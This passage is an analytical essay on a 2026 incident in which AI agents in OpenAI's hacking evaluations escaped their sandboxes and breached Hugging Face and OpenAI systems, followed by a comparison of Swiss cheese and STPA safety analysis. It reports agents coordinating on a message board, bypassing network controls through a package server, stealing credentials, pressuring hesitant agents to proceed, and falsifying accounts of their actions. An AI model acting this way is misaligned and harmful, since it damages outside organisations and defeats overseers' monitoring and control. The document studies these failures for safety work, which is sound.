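Many agents on the board had tasks they couldn't complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the hacking. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent obtained its flag. But their instructions said that other methods would fail, and the published ExploitGym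 paper describes such a check, so they spent days looking for ways to get past it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next morning, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

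A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role because agents had also attacked its internal systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. By 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets. They read 956 in all, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed it had replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI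 disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Investigators from METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

These counts are fairly reliable. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They searched for the agents that had written 100 random messages and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Their account of why the agents acted is less certain. Three people had six days on site to read records that often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. This model had taken part in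 the attack, and they found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents and what they did, but OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the events in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't query the internal research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They received a nearly complete set of records only on their third visit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

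Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a large stake in the outcome chose both the investigators and what they saw. The investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were, which is its most important limit for judging the layers. The outside evidence therefore concerns what the agents did, and we depend almost entirely on OpenAI for an account of why each safeguard failed and whether others would have worked.

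### How the layers weakened one another

The package server was supposed to reduce the agents' contact with the internet, but it had internet access itself so that it could fetch software. Agents in different sandboxes could also use it. Both isolation and the network limits therefore depended on it. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got there through the package server.

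A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) attributed the whole escalation to "a single piece of shared infrastructure" with more access than it needed. This is nearly right, since agents first reached the internet through the package server. From 9 July, however, they also had a more convenient route through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

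The shared credential further weakened the separation between sandboxes. OpenAI had given it to many workloads so that they could all install software. In May, agents used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw, and in June they used it as a starting point to gain administrator rights. It was the kind of common cause of failure that reliability engineers look for. Removing it was sensible but didn't restore isolation, because agents could build the July board with only the access they needed to install software. The investigators believed that the product had never been designed to prevent its users from communicating.

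Network limits sometimes gave agents a reason to look for ways around them. The spreadsheet agent's task was impossible only because OpenAI had cut off its internet access. According to OpenAI, agents in training were especially likely to probe their environment when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. The bright vests similarly led people to interrupt nurses more often, but here a better-designed task would have removed the problem while keeping the network limit. The warning about how ExploitGym scored flags was meant to discourage cheating, but it led agents that already had the right answer to keep attacking other systems.

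### When containment fails during training

While the first message board and the route to the internet were open, OpenAI trained some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found cases in which agents broke into parts of their environment to complete a task and received a reward for it, which can make a model more likely to do so again. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it.

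During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents collaborate through an approved tool.

A hole in containment therefore probably weakened alignment training, and the less well-aligned model then probed containment more. Hollnagel and Leveson criticized the Swiss cheese model for leaving out this kind of feedback. The evidence isn't conclusive, because probing might have increased anyway as the model became more capable. OpenAI could check by training a similar model in an environment without the leaks.

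Alignment also failed, and the failure spread from one agent to another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not involve them. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Other agents refused, and one reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Their refusals did little to protect Hugging Face while hundreds of others carried on.

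An agent that escaped its sandbox could also interfere with monitoring. In at least 96 (about 7%) of the records that METR and Redwood's investigators examined, an agent had falsified part of the account of its actions. They found only small experiments but could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. The two statements conflict unless they concern different records or different runs. Agents did not seem inclined to falsify their written reasoning, which is one argument for monitoring it.

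### Signals in three places

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had noticed nearly everything that would matter a week later. A team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May. The responders on 27 June had also seen the board, and knew that agents were using the server to move through the network. The staff who handled the outage had found that somebody had gained administrator rights. The leaders responsible for the July response did not connect these facts. They approved repairs for a compromised server, but the larger problem was that the agents were cooperating to get out.

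With that knowledge, they might have kept the evaluations paused until they could separate the agents from one another. Or they might have restarted anyway, as the on-call staff had let the June run continue. OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how clear the warnings were. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says "should have".

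Security practitioners preferred the stronger wording. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the package server and still added too little monitoring to detect the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His argument is strong about what OpenAI should have monitored, because by 7 July it knew which server the agents would probably target.

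### Whether independent controls answer nonlinear attacks

In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "proceed linearly", because agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately. It also concludes that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls".

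"Linearly" here describes an attacker who works through steps in order. Leveson uses the word for causes that act in only one direction. The incident fit neither pattern, because agents tried many routes in parallel and weak containment probably affected the training of the agents that later tested it.

Independent controls would address part of the problem. In July, control of one server was enough to defeat both isolation and the network limits. OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and another in the wider infrastructure. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services so that none of them offers an easier way around these layers.

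The report goes further and argues that multiple independent controls would force agents to "simultaneously circumvent the full suite". The agents in July did not have to act simultaneously, because they posted credentials, tools and results on the board, where one agent could start from the point another had reached. Their work remained useful even after many of them had ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind.

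Even fully independent layers protect much less when attackers can keep each success and move on to the next layer. Suppose there are three such layers, and each attempt to defeat one succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker who must defeat all three in a single try needs 1/*p*³ tries on average, while an attacker who can defeat them one at a time needs only 3/*p*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the first attacker needs a billion tries and the second needs 3,000.

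To benefit from multiplying the probabilities, a defender also has to make attackers lose their progress, by replacing credentials, rebuilding servers and stopping runs quickly. OpenAI replaced credentials and rebuilt the server in early July. The rebuild removed the old messages but could not undo any habits the model had acquired in training.

Independence can also be harmful if it extends to the people who read the alerts. Two sensors are more useful if one can fail without the other, but somebody has to see what both detect. IANS recommends comparing agents' activity across separate runs, because some actions look suspicious only when viewed together. OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response and define which teams must take part and who can stop a run.

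OpenAI also proposes having AI agents continuously attack its research environments to find combinations of weaknesses that separate inspections would miss. This fits the first lesson better than independent controls do because it would test the layers together. The agents may still overlook some of the same attack routes as the people and models that built the defences.

### How rare the "confluence" was

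OpenAI's technical report attributes the misaligned behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks in ExploitGym, persistence over long periods, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. This explanation is close to Perneger's summary of the Swiss cheese model, in which holes line up by chance.

None of the three was unusual by July. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its target programs might be impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent. The combination had already occurred in May, when agents with tasks they couldn't complete kept trying, left notes for one another and reached the internet. The same pattern returned within a day of the restart, on a server OpenAI had just rebuilt to prevent some of it.

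| Date | What had happened by then |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first wrote a file to the package server |
| 12 May | An agent left a message asking others for help |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over it |
| 8 July | Agents had both internet access and a message board again |

OpenAI says that agents rarely improvised ways to communicate during training. That could still be true of any single agent, but an experiment with tens of thousands of agents is much more likely to include one that starts a message board. Other agents then only have to find it. In July, 53 agents had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message.

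The word is more defensible for the final outcome because, as far as OpenAI's report shows, agents had been using the server for months without seriously damaging an outside company. Similar incidents make even that less certain. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports more than ten incidents at OpenAI. These included attempts to break into organisations without being told to, and lesser misbehaviour such as inventing data.

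"Unexpected" is probably accurate for the leaders who approved the restart, but other people in the company had seen enough to expect more.

### Whether the production safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI says that the safeguards around its public models would have detected the incident. It offers four pieces of evidence:

- **Classifiers.** They would have flagged ExploitGym answers as dangerous.
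- **Instructions and software around the model.** With the production versions, models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.
- **Auto-review.** In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
- **Chain-of-thought monitoring.** The current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

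The evidence about classifiers is the least informative. ExploitGym tests whether models can hack software, so a classifier that blocks hacking might have prevented the attack, but it would also have blocked honest attempts at the test.

Even with the hundredfold reduction, seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. Those seven might have achieved little without the others' help, or they might have started another message board. Testing agents one at a time doesn't show how they influence each other, so OpenAI would have to rerun the whole experiment with thousands of agents in a sealed environment to find out.

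The monitoring claim is more relevant, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI's evidence comes from running its monitors on past activity, and it says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. The system it describes as "currently deployed" may therefore be better at recognising this incident than the one it could have switched on in July. An alert also has to lead someone to act, and the run continued after OpenAI had an accurate alert on 27 June.

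OpenAI's new rules require staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold.

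### Better containment or better-behaved agents

Outside commentators disagreed about which layer most needed attention. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the incident as primarily a security problem. They argue that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented it, and that extra spending on control is likely to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. However, they deny that thirty-year-old security methods are enough for AI agents, and they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

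Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more doubtful about containment. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Agents may be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, they will search hard for any remaining holes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, similarly complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

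The failures before the restart support Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because shared credentials and ignored alerts are familiar problems with known remedies. The events after it support Cotra's view, because OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and agents found another within hours. But the leaks also affected training, which makes the choice between control and alignment less sharp than either side suggests. Better containment in May would have kept agents from earning rewards for getting out, so it might also have produced a better-behaved model by July.

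*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by *The Straits Times*, reports that two employees had warned top executives months before the incident. According to messages that the *New York Times* saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company then added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces the investigation's opening paragraphs in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

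Pressure to meet a release date is a latent condition in Reason's sense. It could have weakened several layers at once by discouraging people from pausing tests, extending monitoring or replacing a convenient shared server. The messages show that executives received a warning and put speed first, but determining whether the schedule influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July would require the records of those decisions. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

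## What an analysis of control finds that a list of layers misses

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to a security alert by advising that the hacking evaluation that triggered it did not need to stop. Someone checking a list of layers would count the monitoring as a success, because it raised the alert. An analyst using Leveson's STAMP would examine who received the alert, what they knew and what they could do about it.

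### Accidents as a loss of control

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes STAMP as a model of how accidents happen, and STPA as a method that uses the model to find hazards in advance. In STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system's behaviour within limits, called constraints. For example, aircraft in flight must stay a minimum distance apart, and air traffic controllers enforce this by instructing pilots and watching where the aircraft go.

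A system can break a constraint even if all its parts work as designed. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. Engineers expected the sensors to also give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements left this out. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

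STAMP describes such cases with a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a picture of the process that may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brake. While the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly fall to zero. The brake controller may then treat the aircraft as stationary and fail to brake while it is still rolling down the runway.

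### The four steps of STPA

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of confidential data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: the plant must not release the material.
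2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what controls each process. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions and arrows pointing up for feedback. An arrow doesn't mean that anyone will obey the command or send the feedback. Drawing the diagram can already reveal a flaw, such as a person who must make a decision without the necessary information.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. The analyst must also state the circumstances that make it unsafe.
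4. **Find the scenarios that cause them.** The analyst asks why a controller might act unsafely, for instance because of a bad procedure or a false picture of the situation. The analyst also asks why a correct command might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but an analyst can still overlook cases within each type.

They also tell analysts to record an unsafe action even when another safeguard should prevent the harm. For example, pilots can brake by hand, but analysts still list the automatic brake's failure to act. This discourages people from tolerating a weakness on the grounds that another layer will probably make up for it.

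### The steps applied to 27 June

The analysis below is an illustration made with hindsight from published documents. Neither OpenAI nor METR published an STPA of the decision.

The loss to prevent is damage to another organisation's systems or data. The hazard is that agents in an evaluation can act outside their sandboxes. The resulting constraints are that agents must stay inside and that, if any get out, staff must detect and stop them before they do harm.

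| Part of the loop | On 27 June |
|---|---|
| Controller | The on-call staff, who advised on whether to stop the run |
| Controlled process | The evaluation run and the package server its agents were using |
| Control action | Stopping the run |
| Feedback they had | An alert that something was scanning the network for open ports, and their own finding that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network |
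| Feedback they may have lacked | The agents' new administrator accounts, their written reasoning, and what another team had seen in May |
| Their picture of the situation | Not published |

The situation was worse than the alert suggested. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had gained administrator rights over the server at 20:15 UTC the previous evening and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. The report lists an unauthorised account among responders' findings from 5 July, but not among those from 27 June.

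Some of the missing feedback already existed in the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's summary quotes an agent on 26 June: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" "Reader" was the ordinary credential that many agents shared. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have alerted the on-call staff to this discovery, but OpenAI was not running one on the evaluation.

Stopping the run could have been unsafe in four ways:

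| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | Staff let the run continue while its agents control a server that other sandboxes use |
| Wrongly given | Staff stop only one run while agents in other runs can still use the message board |
| Mistimed | Staff stop the run after its agents have left behind accounts or credentials that others can use |
| Wrong duration | Staff pause evaluations but restart them before separating the agents from one another |

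The first happened on 27 June. The last happened when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July.

The third shows that a quick decision to stop would not have been enough. The administrator accounts already existed when the alert arrived, so staff would also have needed to delete them and revoke the agents' credentials. Still, stopping that day would have helped. The agents had downloaded a plugin for running their own commands on the server, but the first use OpenAI can confirm was early on 29 June.

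The fourth step is to ask why the staff let the run continue. There are several possible explanations:

- **A false picture.** The evaluation asked agents to hack software, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the test.
- **No rule.** The staff may have understood what was happening but had no instruction to stop a run because agents were communicating. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.
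- **Unclear authority.** OpenAI says that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but not who made the final decision. It now plans to clarify who can pause or end an activity.
- **No easy way to stop.** OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. Without one, stopping the right agents may have been slow or disruptive.

These explanations call for different remedies. Better feedback would correct a false picture, but it would do little for someone who understood the danger and lacked the authority to act. OpenAI's planned changes address all four explanations, but that doesn't prove that all four contributed. The investigation by METR and Redwood covered the agents' behaviour, so it can't show which ones did. OpenAI would need to interview the people on call and publish what they knew.

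### What a list of layers would record

A list of layers for the same moment would show isolation, the network limits and alignment training as failed, the classifiers and reasoning monitors as absent, and the security tool as working.

An analyst could add incident response as another layer and draw a hole in it. This would be accurate, but a hole labelled "staff did not stop the run" would only restate what happened. The two methods lead an analyst to ask different questions:

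| A list of layers | An analysis of control |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards were in place, and which held? | Who could stop the run, and who made the decision? |
| Which safeguard was missing? | What did the decision-maker know, and what did others know? |
| Could one event defeat several safeguards? | Would the command have worked if someone had given it? |
| How often does each safeguard fail? | What could make a correct decision come too late? |

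The list shows at a glance how many of OpenAI's usual safeguards were absent from the test. An analyst who began with the on-call staff instead might take a long time to notice this, or might never ask why nobody had switched on the monitors.

The questions on the left also lead more naturally to measurement. STPA is a worst-case analysis and gives no probabilities. It can show that a stop command might arrive too late, but not whether this would happen once a year or once a century. It also can't replace the joint failure rates that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for safeguards around a language model.

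### How close this is to Reason

Hopkins writes that there is nothing wrong with Leveson's approach and that it is "very similar to Reason's". He uses "barriers", "defences", "safeguards" and "controls" interchangeably. The handbook supports this, because it counts barriers and redundancy among the ways to control a system. Reason would probably have called a missing rule about stopping runs a latent condition, while in STPA it is a flaw in how the controller decides. Both descriptions lead an investigator from the on-call staff to the people who wrote their procedures.

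The handbook exaggerates the difference between STAMP and Reason's model when it calls dominoes and Swiss cheese slices "essentially equivalent" to a chain of failures. Hopkins had good answers to that criticism. STAMP also shares a weakness with Reason's model, since an investigator can describe almost any accident as inadequate control, just as one can draw a hole in every slice.

The two approaches differ more in what they require of an analyst than in what they allow. Reason's theory allows an investigator to ask what the on-call staff knew, but the investigator can fill in a row of slices without asking. STPA requires an analyst to look for the feedback that each controller needs. Hopkins is therefore right that the underlying ideas are similar, but an investigator in a hurry could reach different findings with each method.

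Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed a train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England using three methods, which were STAMP, AcciMap and a model based on the Swiss cheese model. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model still offers a way to think about whole systems. They also thought that STAMP might suit researchers better than practitioners, who have to trade thoroughness for speed. This supports Hopkins, although one accident isn't enough to tell which method would find more in general.

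### Published analyses of AI systems

A year before the alert at OpenAI, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) described a similar failure to stop an agent. Mylius analysed an imaginary company that uses an AI agent for research on confidential code. The company has automated monitors, a human auditor and a team that can shut the agent down. He listed 18 hazards and took one, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, through the remaining steps of the analysis.

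In one scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out data but leaves the agent running under closer monitoring, because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nobody finds out because the system doesn't check that the memory is empty. The second scenario is easy to miss in a list of layers, where "memory reset" would look like a safeguard already in place.

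Mylius compared his findings with an earlier safety argument for the same imaginary company and found causes that were not explicit in that argument. But the earlier argument was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so this was an easy test. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) published a broader analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, in the same month as the alert. They modelled a typical AI company from public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and used STPA to study its internal use of a coding agent. They found that a command to stop the agent could arrive too late, either because the approval procedure is slow or because a warning waits in a queue before reaching the person who needs it.

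Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA, a related method that searches a planned system's documents for gaps. They found that public frameworks described four kinds of control action, including pausing or restricting a model's use, without naming anyone with the authority to carry them out. The documents did name someone who could expand a model's use. Companies may have assigned the missing powers internally without saying so, they note, but OpenAI's plan to clarify decision rights suggests that responsibilities were still unclear in at least one company.

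Their third method, FRAM, produced the finding most relevant to independence between layers. Hollnagel developed it to study how ordinary variations in people's work combine. In their model, one set of company policies shapes how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and how monitors watch it. Under pressure to work faster, staff might grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything and leave the review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken all four safeguards.

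This resembles Rasmussen's account of defences that decay under pressure to save money. A list would show four layers throughout, because none has disappeared. But FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best and not trying to defeat the controls, so it is poorly suited to analysing agents like those in July, which looked for ways around their restrictions.

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and did not confirm that any of these problems occurs at a real company. Their finding that a stop command might come too late is unsurprising, but they usefully connect the delay to particular gaps that a company can check, such as an unnamed decision-maker or an alert that nobody reads in time.

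*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The team had contact with people who develop real AI systems. The steps worked for all three cases but needed adapting. For example, people disagree about which generated images are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. The team turned its experience into a guideline called PHASE, which they say helps analysts connect a harm to the people who can reduce it and notice hazards that build up from several separate problems. They reached these conclusions mainly by reflecting on their own analyses, so the study is better evidence that STPA can be applied to AI than that it outperforms other methods.

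Mylius discusses using language models to do part of the analysis, as do Carlucci and colleagues, who used one to suggest scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model. It found that the tool might fail to log a call to the model, or email a report before anyone had resolved the errors in it. The model might also overlook the same hazards as the AI system it is helping to assess.

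None of these studies compared STPA with a layer-based method on the same AI system. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) came closest by applying both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to the development of image generators, but the second method lists the ways each component or step can fail and does not analyze layers. Carlucci and colleagues rejected bow tie diagrams, fault trees and event trees on theoretical grounds without trying them. The case for STPA over a list of layers in AI therefore depends on arguments and worked examples.

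### What the method costs

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found everything that older methods such as fault trees found, along with many more scenarios, and that it cost much less. Those older methods take more work than listing layers. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and as evidence they cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on it.

The AI studies give some idea of how much effort such an analysis takes. For the insulin system alone, Rismani met with two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the reliability of a service. Correcting them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That seems worth the effort, but an analysis that takes months would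 have to be finished before an incident to be of any use during it, since OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after investigating the July outage.

Companies may also find the method hard to fit into their work. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and Smart (2022) interviewed 30 people in industry about STPA and failure mode analysis. The methods seemed to offer a useful structure, but were hard to combine with the fast pace of machine learning. Even trained analysts can struggle with the last step of STPA. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for that step, partly to help new practitioners "who may get stuck". Mylius replies that a company can start with its most serious hazards and reuse much of the work for other products.

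The results also depend on where an analyst draws the system's boundary. The handbook advises including whatever the designers have some control over, but analysts can disagree about what that covers. If the analysis of 27 June includes only the research infrastructure, the on-call staff are at the top of the diagram and the remedy is probably better procedures. If it includes executives, their release schedule becomes a control on everyone below them, and an analyst would ask whether it discouraged people from stopping tests. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably produce different diagrams and hazards from the same documents. The diagrams at least make these choices visible, so others can challenge them.

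A row of cheese slices is much easier to explain than a control diagram. Mylius admits that control diagrams can look complex or confusing at first, but he thinks they help people who must make quick decisions about an unfamiliar system. Perneger's survey found that many people who knew the Swiss cheese model well misread its parts, so an easy picture can still mislead. A useful control diagram can also be small. One for the decision of 27 June would need little more than the on-call staff, the run, the package server, whoever had the authority to stop the run, and the team that had seen the message board in May.
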